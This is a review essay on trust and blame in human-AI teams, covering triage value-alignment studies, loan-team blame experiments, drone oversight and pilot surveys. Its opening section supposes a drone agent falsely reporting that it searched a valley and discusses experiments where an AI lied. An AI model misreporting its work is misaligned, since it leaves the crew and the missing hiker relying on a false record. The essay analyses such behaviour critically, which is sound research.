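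The likely reason is what each explanation reveals. Suppose the navigator orders the drone into a valley and the agent refuses. "The gusts there are stronger than I can handle" shows that the refusal was a safety judgement rather than defiance, and the navigator can check the forecast or repeat the order when the wind drops. If the agent instead falsely reports that it has searched the valley, "I wanted to save battery" confirms that the false report was deliberate. The crew also has little reason to believe an explanation from an agent that has just lied. The scouts in the experiment by Kox and colleagues reacted similarly when their partner explained that it had knowingly risked their safety.

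Requiring the agent to always explain itself is therefore a poor way to raise trust. Having it explain refusals but not lies would be worse, because the agent would hide the information that should lower the crew's trust.

A more useful rule would treat refusals and false reports differently. When the agent departs from an order, it should give its reason, before acting if there is time. It should never make a false report, but if it does, correcting it is most urgent, because the hiker may be in the unsearched valley. The reason for the lie can go into a log for whoever decides whether the agent flies again. Even for refusals, "always" may be too strong, because someone reading a scenario has time for an explanation, while a navigator on two radios may need only "too windy".

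People's agreement with an AI may matter more than its explanations. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave 263 civilians with no medical training written cases about triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first. Participants made their own choices, then saw a synthetic decision-maker choose either as they had or the opposite way in similar cases. One group saw explanations by default, another had to click a button for them, and a third got none.

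Participants trusted the decision-maker more when it made the choice they would have made. In the group that could open an explanation with a button, agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. None of the differences between the explanation groups was statistically significant. Compared with an explanation behind a button, having no explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant, and by about 0.90 when it agreed. The estimated benefit of an explanation was therefore larger under disagreement, which doesn't support Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations helped most where people already agreed with the decision.

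### Matching an AI to one person's values

An AI that makes the same choice as its user is only crudely aligned with the user's values, since two people can agree on one casualty and disagree on the next. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded a more ambitious form of alignment in its In the Moment programme. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as building algorithms for battlefield triage that share the decision-making attributes of trusted humans. Turek defines trust as willingness to delegate a difficult decision, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude.

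A decision attribute is a person's lasting tendency to give one consideration more or less weight when there is no single right answer. McVay, de Visser and colleagues use four in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Merit focus is how much people rank patients by the patients' moral responsibility for the situation. Affiliation focus is how much they favour patients connected with their own military unit. Personal safety is the priority they give to protecting themselves when triage becomes dangerous. "Search or stay" is how inclined they are to look for more casualties instead of treating the ones they have.

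*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) measures an attribute called "volume of life", the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. A medic who scores high might treat several moderately injured patients before a single severely wounded one. The researchers ask a person to decide a series of cases that force this trade-off. Each answer has a value on the attribute, and the researchers smooth these values into a curve that shows how often the person favors each side. They then do the same with an AI's answers.

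The alignment score depends on how far apart the two curves are. Cohn and colleagues measure this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the person's distribution, Q the AI's and M the average of the two, the divergence is

D = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x)).

D is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so 1 − D can serve as a score with a maximum of 1.

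To simplify, suppose that every case offers only two options, and that a medic takes the one that saves more lives in eight cases out of ten. An AI that also does so in eight cases scores 1, one that does so in four scores 0.88, and one that does so in two scores 0.72. That last score is high for an AI with the reverse of the medic's habits. Even the AI that scores 1 could disagree with the medic on four of the ten cases, if the two make their exceptions for different patients. The score compares how often each of them chooses each option, but a medic deciding whether to hand over the next casualty may care more about which cases they disagree on.

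The AI also has to be adjustable. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) adjusted models without retraining them. They wrote instructions that defined an attribute, such as fairness or risk aversion, and described how a person with a high or low level of it decides. For each case, they sampled five answers under the "high" instructions and five under the "low" ones. If the target was high fairness, an option gained votes from the first set and lost votes from the second. With the largest model they tested, a version of Llama 2, the share of choices that matched a low target rose from 51% without instructions to 76% with them and 86% with the voting as well. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are outdated, but the method shows that simple instructions and voting can change an AI's priorities.

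### What the alignment score predicted

In the first study, Cohn and colleagues asked 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics to rate decision-makers without telling them whether these were human or AI. Alignment did not significantly predict trust. One suspected cause was that the researchers had used about 12 cases per attribute, while their preliminary analyses had suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. In the next study, they added injury-severity scores to the cases and showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but not for "quality of life", the priority given to patients who should function well after treatment.

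Cohn and colleagues then rescored the same data with a new method, which estimated each person's profile by comparison with a larger reference group. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they devised it after seeing the old one fail for quality of life. Researchers who keep revising a measure until the expected result appears will sometimes find it by luck, so the rescored result needs to be tested on a new sample.

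Other teams in the programme provide firmer support. Summerville and colleagues report two studies in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025). In the first, people judged decision-makers in a mass-casualty scenario, and closer alignment predicted more trust across six attributes. The second study made the medical details more realistic and added two types of AI algorithm. Alignment again predicted trust, as well as willingness to use the AI.

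McVay and colleagues tested military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and their analysis covers 64. Each participant first completed an assessment of the four attributes. The researchers then showed them decisions by an AI set to a profile close to their own, an AI set to a profile far from it, and an unaligned baseline AI. Participants rated their trust in each and chose which they would delegate to.

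Alignment predicted which of two AIs a medic would pick, but was a poor predictor of how much the medic trusted it. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the AI was matched on a single attribute and 0.23 when it was matched on several. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, and the rest comes from things such as how generous a rater is. The results are compatible because a forced choice removes most of that other variation and counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

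The participants judged records of decisions and did not work alongside the AI. McVay and colleagues also checked the profiles in a freer virtual-reality triage exercise, where the assessments predicted whom people treated and evacuated first. This suggests that the attributes are more than artefacts of the questionnaires, but it doesn't show that a medic who shares an AI's priorities would rely on it when treating real casualties. The studies are also not fully independent, since they belong to one programme and Summerville is a co-author of the military study.

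A forced choice also can't show whether people would delegate at all. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let people refuse to delegate. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with prepared replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because going shows care. Another recommended it because going would strengthen the user's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

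When asked whom they would consult about such a dilemma, participants chose the third type of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, in 40% of cases. They chose the fully aligned adviser in 31% and the one that shared only their decision in 29%. Participants may have wanted to hear disagreement from an adviser that shared their values. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have chosen this adviser because they wanted to stay at home.

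The preference did not carry over to new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates. In these tasks, participants could also reject all three advisers. They did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult an adviser, and in 38% when it would act for them in the same tasks. Participants who did let an adviser act showed no clear preference among the three types. Sharing a user's values was evidently not enough to get permission to act. A medic with more casualties than they can treat may be less likely to refuse an AI's help, because refusing could leave someone untreated. In ordinary office work, though, a team should expect many people to refuse to let an AI act for them, however well its values match theirs.

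### When the user's values are the problem

An AI matched to a medic's values also inherits the bad ones, such as affiliation focus. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A medic who puts lightly wounded comrades ahead of a dying enemy soldier breaks that rule, and so would an AI aligned with the medic. If the findings of the alignment studies hold here, the medic would tend to trust that AI more than a law-abiding one. The method of Hu and colleagues can also align an AI with either high or low fairness, and low fairness can mean favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status.

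The alignment score measures only how closely the AI resembles its user, so Cohn and colleagues are mistaken to describe it as a measure of trustworthiness. An AI might deserve a medic's reliance even if it weighs things somewhat differently, for instance because it is much better at spotting internal bleeding. In *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, McVay and de Visser (2025) write that researchers need to test whether aligned systems are better as well as more trusted. The trust and delegation results show only whether people trust them more.

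More trust may also be the wrong goal. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues from experiments on grave decisions that people already tend to trust AI too much, and that an AI aligned with human welfare will often have to counter this. Resemblance to the user would instead increase trust, and tailored explanations might too. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn that explanations fitted to a user's criteria can steer the user's decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible.

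The programme has a partial answer in Turek's phrase "trusted humans". The AI could be modelled on an experienced surgeon whose judgement the service has examined, rather than on whoever is on duty. This would avoid copying a biased medic, but it gives up some of the benefit that the studies measured, because they found that people trust an AI that resembles them. A medic who differs from the surgeon would probably trust the surgeon's AI less, and this loss of trust would be greater for a more biased medic.

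A second answer is that alignment is meant only for cases in which competent experts disagree, not for decisions such as whether to stop a severe bleed. Within the range of acceptable choices, matching the AI to the user does no harm and may help the two work together. This answer is incomplete because medics cannot always recognise that range, and the attributes themselves cover choices both inside and outside it.

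Before the AI is adjusted to anyone, somebody has to decide which choices are matters of judgement. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones can be, but choosing between casualties by unit membership often isn't.

Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment*, offer a way to enforce such a line. They check an aligned AI's decisions against the profession's formal rules, which in their demonstration are the US military's guidelines for tactical combat casualty care. Because professionals sometimes have good reason to depart from a rule, the check also searches for similar past decisions in which a departure was justified. This is the most practical of the replies, because the user's values affect only what the rules leave open. Its weak point is the collection of past decisions. If a unit has habitually treated its own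 people first and nobody objected, the check could wrongly accept that conduct as justified by precedent.

Designers can also aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible, the approach that Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) favour in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. An aligned AI could then tell the medic when its recommendation follows from the medic's own priorities, and what a colleague with different priorities would do. Some participants preferred an adviser that shared their values but disagreed with their decision, which suggests that some users would welcome this.

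Such a warning works only if someone reads it before the AI acts. The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and aims to delegate decisions to AI with no human in the loop, in cybersecurity as well as triage, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors. Without a human in the loop, the check against professional rules would itself have to stop an unlawful choice before the AI carried it out.

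## Experiments on who is held responsible when the team does harm

People who work with an AI teammate can usually refuse its advice or stop it, and they are more likely to do so if they feel responsible for the outcome. If working with the agent weakens that feeling, the team may behave worse even if the agent itself behaves well.

Experiments with money suggest how this could happen. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they could do so by setting a general goal rather than telling the machine to lie. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient significantly less. Prosocial people were more likely to involve the AI, so the smaller gifts probably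 weren't due to selfish people choosing it. Hüholt and Szech gave 5,639 people a real moral decision, and more of them handed it over when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person.

The machine in these experiments was a delegate, which is not quite a teammate, but the results show that some people welcome the chance to distance themselves from a decision by delegating it to a machine.

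### Blame in a bank's lending team

After a team does harm, though, observers seem to shift responsibility back towards the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank, made up of either an employee and an AI system or two employees. An audit found that the team had made a harmful mistake, but participants weren't told which member had caused it. Some participants imagined being an employee on the team, while others judged a fictional one. They used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members, with 100 meaning that all of it fell on that employee.

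| Study | Whom participants judged | Mistake | Human's share beside an AI | Human's share beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | An employee | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Themselves | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | An employee | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
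| 4 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points larger in every comparison when the teammate was an AI. (The paper's overview gives 14 points for the falsified finances, but the figures in its detailed analysis are consistent only with 13.) The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

In the first study, people paired with an AI gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility, while people paired with a colleague gave themselves only 41 points. The AI may therefore mainly have made it harder to shift blame onto a partner. Answers about the human-AI pair also varied more in the first three studies, so a real loan officer could meet some colleagues who blame the officer for nearly everything and others who blame the software.

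Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to autonomy, because people see the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to question or override it. In Study 2, the human's share rose by an average of 12.2 points, and perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of them, less than half. Participants also rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have described the human as freer in order to justify the blame. Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI did not significantly threaten people's sense of self-worth, and although participants saw less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague, this did not predict how they divided the blame.

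The slider let participants assign responsibility only to the human and the software, not to the bank or the vendor. Participants may have favoured the human end because "responsible" hardly applies to software, which can't be disciplined or pay compensation. The studies were not preregistered, and every participant judged an imagined case. Still, four samples gave the same result, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

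Pairing an employee with an AI may therefore make the employee the main target of blame, regardless of their formal role. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend deciding who may override the AI, which of its outputs are binding and how the system logs its recommendations. They also expect this shift in blame to reverse where an organisation gives the AI broad authority. If they are right, the findings may not apply to highly autonomous teammates.

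### Less responsibility under AI advice

Schelble and colleagues (2026) found a seemingly opposite result in the experiment on ethically hard decisions. Participants felt less stressed and less responsible when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human.

The bank's AI shared the work, whereas Schelble's only advised. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) partly tests whether that difference matters. Decision-makers read advice from GPT-4, advice from a person or no advice, then chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Then 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice. On average, they spent 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice and 4.3 punishing one that followed selfish advice, whether the advice came from the AI or a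 person. They also rated people who had followed selfish AI advice about 2 points out of 100 more responsible than people who had followed selfish human advice.

So observers put slightly more responsibility on the human when the AI gives advice, too. The shift is much smaller than in the bank case but in the same direction. The difference between advice and joint work therefore can't by itself explain why Schelble's participants felt less responsible.

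A better explanation is that the experiments measured different things. The bank studies measured a person's share of the responsibility, while the others measured how responsible a person felt, and the share can rise as the feeling falls. Suppose a loan officer working with a colleague rates both their own responsibility and the colleague's at 60 out of 100. The officer's share is half. Working with an AI, the officer rates their own responsibility at 50 and the AI's at 30. The officer feels less responsible than before, but their share has risen to 50 of the 80 points, or 63%.

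Timing also matters, because Schelble's participants were facing a decision, whereas those in the bank study already knew that harm had been done and someone had to answer for it. No experiment described here asked the same people at both moments. The finding about advice is unsettled too, because Leib and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which people felt they shared responsibility to the same degree whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

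The results are therefore compatible. A person may feel less responsible while there is time to prevent a harm and still receive more of the blame afterwards. A designer should tell people before the decision what they will answer for. In the drone crew, the agent could end a recommendation with "your decision" and name the navigator. These experiments did not test whether such a reminder changes anyone's behaviour, and the next experiment suggests that wording alone may have little effect.

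### An overseer with one button

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone got into trouble and the interface listed six possible actions. A simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, so participants could choose from six, four, two or one. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

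Overseers with a single option felt less responsible than those with more, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Two options were enough to avoid this, and four or six made no further difference. Overseers with a single option did not hold the developer more responsible than the others did, so they had not simply shifted their own responsibility to the developer.

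The single option also helped people decide faster and more accurately. Narrowing the list improved accuracy only when it left one option. But the simulated AI never greyed out the right answer in the first nine videos. If an AI sometimes did, the gain would shrink and the overseer would be less able to notice the error.

Participants with one option could still refuse it, but across all groups people rejected every action offered in fewer than 2% of decisions. This is a problem for the common design in which an agent proposes an action and a human approves it. A navigator who can only accept or decline the drone's next turn has final authority in principle but may rarely use it. Showing the navigator two workable routes would probably increase their sense of responsibility more than a statement about who is in charge. Faas and colleagues warn against adding pseudo-choices, which could make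 people feel responsible for something they can't control.

The same result applies to logs, where an entry that reads "navigator approved" makes it look as if the navigator made the decision. A fair log would also record which options the screen offered, what the agent advised and how many seconds the navigator had. The advice belongs in the log because Leib's evaluators judged a selfish act more harshly if the person had ignored good advice.

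### Rank and a human face

Designers can also change an agent's apparent rank. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone in a simple air-traffic game. A simulated teammate recommended routes, with the same error rates throughout. Between rounds, it appeared as either a human-like figure with a voice or a silent machine. It wore one, two or three stars and participants held two, so it was their subordinate, peer or superior.

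Participants were more likely to accept recommendations from human-like agents than from machine-like ones, and from one-star agents than from three-star ones. On a seven-point scale, they blamed the human-like superior 0.6 points more than the human-like subordinate, and 0.9 points more in hard missions.

The evidence is weak. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each teammate had been a leader or a follower, the answers were nearly the same for all ranks, so the stars may not have worked as intended. The human-like figures also differed in hair and eye colour. Gall and Stanton conclude that people accept more blame themselves when working with a low-ranked, human-like agent, but they asked only how much participants blamed the partner. Participants who excused the agent might have blamed the difficulty of the mission instead of themselves. Two earlier studies that they cite make the case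 for rank somewhat stronger. These found that people blamed robot supervisors more for failures and felt more responsible themselves when working with robot peers and subordinates.

A junior role for the AI therefore seems sensible where a human is meant to be responsible for the outcome. But the rank should match what the agent is allowed to decide. A one-star agent that in practice chose every route would escape blame it deserved. Giving the agent a human face is harder to defend, because all six agents were equally reliable and the extra acceptance had nothing to do with performance. The friendly manner of Bailey's Pixie similarly weakened people's response to its errors.

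### Two advisers and a late result

To learn from a failure, a team must also blame the right decision, which is difficult when several agents contribute and the result comes late. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people who commanded a fleet in a naval game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One trained AI recommended how many to send on defence, and another how many to send on attack. Neither always gave good advice, and the final score appeared only at the end.

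Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence, and players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. After a bad game, however, many players kept their defensive approach and attacked later in the next game. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, in which players changed the part of the plan that had mattered less.

That is plausible, but the evidence is a change in strategy, and the analysis doesn't include players' answers about whom they blamed. Both tasks used the same five aircraft, so a player who held back an attack may have correctly concluded that the defence was failing and wanted planes in reserve. Parakh and Feigh mention this possibility. They also identified the best strategy as the one that scored highest in these games, so it isn't proven to be optimal.

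Even the cautious reading supports keeping a separate record for each agent. Suppose the drone crew has one agent for flying and another for screening pictures, and a ground party finds the hiker two days later in a valley the crew had searched. The flying agent may have flown too high, the screening agent may have missed the jacket, or the navigator may have ended the search too early. If the log shows each recommendation, the person's response and what was known at the time, the crew can retrace the search and look for the error, which would be harder with a single entry for "the AI". Parakh and Feigh go further and suggest that the interface should show how much each decision contributed to the result, although calculating that for a real search would be difficult.

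### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers worry about responsibility gaps, cases in which an AI contributes to a harm but is so opaque that it seems impossible to hold anyone responsible. The bank studies suggest that people readily close such gaps by holding the nearest human responsible, though this may be unfair. According to Faas and colleagues, moral responsibility usually requires that the person's action contributed to the harm and that the person understood the situation well enough. A loan officer who sees a score and an "approve" button may meet neither condition.

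*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that responsibility belongs to those who design a system and delegate to it, since the system has no moral agency of its own. This includes the bank and the vendor, which the slider left out. The paper doesn't explain how to divide responsibility among them, and people's judgements don't follow the theory closely. In a study of drivers described in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, people held an AI assistant partly responsible even while insisting that it was only a tool.

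Before the system goes into use, the organisation should decide who is responsible for each decision and check that they have both the information and the power to change the outcome. If they lack either, the organisation should supply what is missing or name somebody else. For the drone, the navigator could answer for the choice of valley, and the company that set the agent's wind limits could answer for a crash within those limits.

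### Moral deskilling

A longer-term worry is moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to recognise and think through moral problems because a machine has been doing it for them. The evidence here is indirect. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Krügel and others in which ChatGPT's advice swayed people's judgement on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. That shows influence on a single answer, but the same people may still judge well without advice later.

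*Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI can trigger moral disengagement, in which people stop applying their own standards to what they do. Disengagement is related to the loss of moral skill, which requires practice to remedy. But people who have disengaged still have the skill, and a clear assignment of responsibility might lead them to use it again.

To detect deskilling, researchers would have to let people make moral decisions with an AI for weeks or months, then test them without it and compare them with a group that never had one. The lending, drone-oversight and air-traffic experiments were far too short for that. Field studies such as *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), on AI advisers in ethical military decisions, are at least closer to real conditions.

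A team could ask people to record their own judgement in some cases before the agent shows its recommendation. This would keep them in practice, and over months the team could use the records to see whether their unaided judgements were getting worse. This takes time, so it suits a lending office or a training exercise better than a search with an hour of daylight left.

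## Interviews and surveys of pilots and other professionals

Many of the experiments described so far used students or online volunteers, who will probably never work with an AI in a cockpit or control room. Interviews and surveys reach professionals who might. Pilots know which tasks leave no time for conversation and what happens after an incident, and open questions may reveal problems that no experiment has tested. Surveys can also show how common a view is, if the respondents are representative of their profession.

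Interviews and surveys do not show how pilots and other professionals would act with an AI teammate. In most of the studies below, respondents had to imagine one. A navigator may sincerely say she would ground a drone after a single false report, then keep it flying because the light is fading. Such answers are good evidence of what professionals expect and will object to, but weak evidence of what they will rely on.

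### Pilots as parents

In *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewers had prepared topics but could follow up on answers. The researchers then looked for themes that recurred across the interviews.

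The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not lose trust in it if it acted unethically. Once they felt it had matured, an unethical act would probably lower their trust. In the drone crew, the navigator might treat a false report in the agent's first week as something to correct, but the same report a year later as a betrayal.

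This forgiveness makes sense if the agent learns from correction. If its rules are fixed, the fault will remain however patient the pilot is. Every other aircraft that runs the software is also likely to have the same fault, and people harmed by early mistakes have not agreed to take part in the agent's training. It is also unclear who decides when the agent is mature enough to act alone, since two pilots in one squadron could easily disagree. A written list of what the agent may do alone, extended as it passes tests, would be safer than each pilot's impression.

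If a mature teammate acted unethically, the pilots would want to understand its processing before trusting it again, but they doubted they could understand it. They would also expect it to show that it was improving or planned to. Lopez and colleagues contrast an infantile teammate, which cannot bear moral responsibility, with an advanced one, whose decisions may be too complex to understand. If both descriptions are right, there may be no stage at which a pilot can both hold the machine accountable and follow its reasoning.

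Fourteen interviews are enough to discover an attitude like this one, but not to estimate how many pilots share it. The same research group also ran the team experiments on ethical violations, so this study is not independent of those experiments.

### Twelve military experts and eight researchers

In March 2023 Sonalysts, a company that develops training software, reported two surveys it had run to help design a simulated mission for research on human-AI teams. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) described the first in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*. They invited 13 Sonalysts employees, all with military backgrounds and experience of command and control, and 12 completed the survey. McCarthy and colleagues described the second in a paper with the same title. They invited 19 researchers from universities and government laboratories, of whom 11 answered part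 of the survey and eight answered all of it.

The samples are tiny, and the military experts all worked for the firm that questioned them. They also had little or no experience with autonomous agents. The systems they had used were things like car navigation, recommender systems and computer-game characters.

The experts answered an open question about what would lead them to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. Three mentioned understanding its decision logic, and others wanted to know about its data or its training. Two wanted a history of good performance, and two wanted the agent to signal when a problem was outside its limits. One asked for a way to view the raw sensor data. Two said erratic or seemingly wrong actions would damage trust, while surprise, action without human involvement, faulty information and bias came up once each.

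The requested raw data and a signal when the agent reaches its limits would partly address the pilots' worry about understanding. A navigator who cannot follow the drone agent's processing can still look at the image it assessed, or learn that it does not work in fog.

Nearly everything on the experts' list concerns competence. Bias is the only plainly ethical item, although one expert wrote elsewhere in the survey that decisions that could injure or kill always need a human component. The pilots interviewed by Lopez and colleagues talked about ethics because the interviewers had raised the topic. The list is therefore weak evidence that military professionals don't care about an agent's ethics, and the interviews are weak evidence that ethics is their first concern.

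The experts also rated prepared statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed most strongly that an agent must notify teammates of progress and changes (4.67) and accept guidance as priorities change (4.50). They gave 4.25 to warning teammates not to rely on the agent where it was likely to fail, and 3.92 to repairing trust after its errors. This order suggests they would rather have an agent prevent misplaced trust than repair trust afterwards. But with 12 respondents, two people could have closed the gap between the last two scores by changing their answers.

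McCarthy and colleagues did not ask the researchers the open question about trust, so the two groups can't be compared on it directly. They did ask the researchers whether an autonomous teammate should be explainable. Two considered this critical, two important, and two desirable but not required. Some wanted to be able to adjust the agent's explainability, and individual researchers wanted to be able to adjust its transparency, trustworthiness, morality and methods of trust repair. Experimenters need to be able to make an agent less trustworthy on purpose, but this would be undesirable on a real mission.

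The groups differed most clearly on roles. Eight of the 12 experts rejected the idea that humans and AI teammates should have interchangeable roles, and only two agreed with it. All eight researchers agreed that they must be able to fill a role with either a human or an AI. This is only partly a disagreement, because the statements were worded differently and the researchers were thinking of a flexible laboratory tool. Still, anyone who uses the experiments as evidence should know that such a laboratory may study AI in roles that military users would never give it.

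### Air traffic control with a digital colleague

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency ran a much larger survey, which closed in January 2024. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports answers from 231 aviation professionals, all with some link to AI. About three quarters worked directly with AI systems, and a similar share were senior staff. The agency recruited them through its own AI community and other online channels, so people interested in AI are probably overrepresented in the sample.

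Respondents read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The agency called the mean of the three ratings an "ethics-based assessment". The average over all scenarios was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint, but 171 people, or about three quarters, rejected at least one scenario. In the lowest-rated scenario, an AI replaced air traffic controllers, who risked losing their skills. The second lowest, at 4.18, was an AI that monitored a pilot's physiological data to judge workload.

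These ratings probably do not measure ethics. The highest score, 4.88, went to an AI that assigned airlines to airport terminals, even though its decisions were potentially biased. Respondents may have worried less about it because it did not directly affect flight safety. The agency also treated AI as a tool and looked at its effects on people, such as their privacy and jobs. The results therefore provide little evidence of how professionals would react to an AI teammate that lied to them.

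One scenario did describe a team, made up of a "Digital Executive" controller and a human planner. The Digital Executive detects aircraft on conflicting paths and resolves the conflicts automatically, using synthetic speech to talk to the aircraft. The planner coordinates the traffic entering and leaving the sector. Of the 201 people who answered the question about acceptance, 58% leaned towards accepting such a teammate, 20% leaned against it and 22% had no opinion.

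The agency asked respondents who leaned against the situation what would make it acceptable and whether they had other ethical concerns. Berlenga divided their answers into 156 points. Human oversight came up most often, in 24 points, followed by clarity about who is responsible (18) and more experience with the system (12). Transparency and a proper definition of the conditions in which the system should operate each came up in 10. These points came from at most 40 people, and the analysis pooled answers to the two questions, so some may be ethical concerns rather than conditions for acceptance.

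Transparency mattered less to the aviation professionals than to the Air Force pilots who were interviewed. This may be because the pilots were discussing how to trust a machine again after it had done something wrong, while the aviation professionals were deciding whether to work with one at all.

The survey also asked respondents to imagine being the human planner when an error by the digital controller let two aircraft get too close, without further consequences. When asked who should be held responsible, 34% chose the organisation that provides the air traffic service, 23% the AI's designer and 13% the human planner. Only 6% thought the planner should be held accountable.

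This is far more lenient than the judgments in the bank experiments, where participants could blame only the employee or the AI and didn't know which had made the mistake. The aviation professionals knew that the AI had failed, and could blame an organisation but not the AI. Participants in the bank experiments may therefore have blamed the employee partly because they could choose no other person or organisation. One aviation respondent still feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine", and 227 of the 231 wanted rules on accountability.

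### Commercial pilots in 2024 and 2025

Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025. Three quarters were airline captains or first officers. The table gives their answers in per cent, grouping the two favourable options together and the two unfavourable options together. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

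| Question | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with pilot tasks | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions | 35 | 39 | 27 |
| Confident in the safety and reliability of AI | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Would trust AI to prevent a mistake without the pilot's intervention | 25 | 39 | 36 |
| Would trust an AI's decision as much as a human's | 17 | 36 | 47 |
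| Important to understand how AI makes decisions | 79 | 15 | 6 |
| Important to have training on the specific AI system | 83 | 13 | 5 |
| Important to be able to override AI and stay engaged | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The pilots' answers are useful, but the paper's summary of them is not reliable. Miller and colleagues write that 73% of the pilots believe AI can make accurate, timely decisions, but that figure includes the 39% who were neutral. The survey's introduction also gave terrain warning systems as an example of simple AI, so some of the pilots who trust AI to "assist" may have been thinking of an alarm rather than a teammate.

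Only 17% of these pilots would trust an AI's decision as much as a human's. In the European survey, 56% felt at least a bit of trust that the digital controller could ensure safety as well as a human one. The European respondents were judging a particular system with a defined job, and most of them worked with AI, whereas the pilots were judging AI decisions in general. To find out whether a crew will accept an agent, a designer should describe that agent and its job, because asking about "AI" may produce a very different answer.

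In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that US service members generally question the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary. Their trust depends on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they think it is, and regulatory oversight.

### Do explanations and signs of improvement restore trust?

Professionals ask for explanations, but experiments have found mixed effects on trust. Detailed explanations have restored trust after a robot's errors, but an explanation lowered trust in an AI that had lied. A pilot who learns why a mature AI teammate acted unethically may therefore trust it less. The explanation is still worth giving, because the pilot has to decide whether to fly with the AI again.

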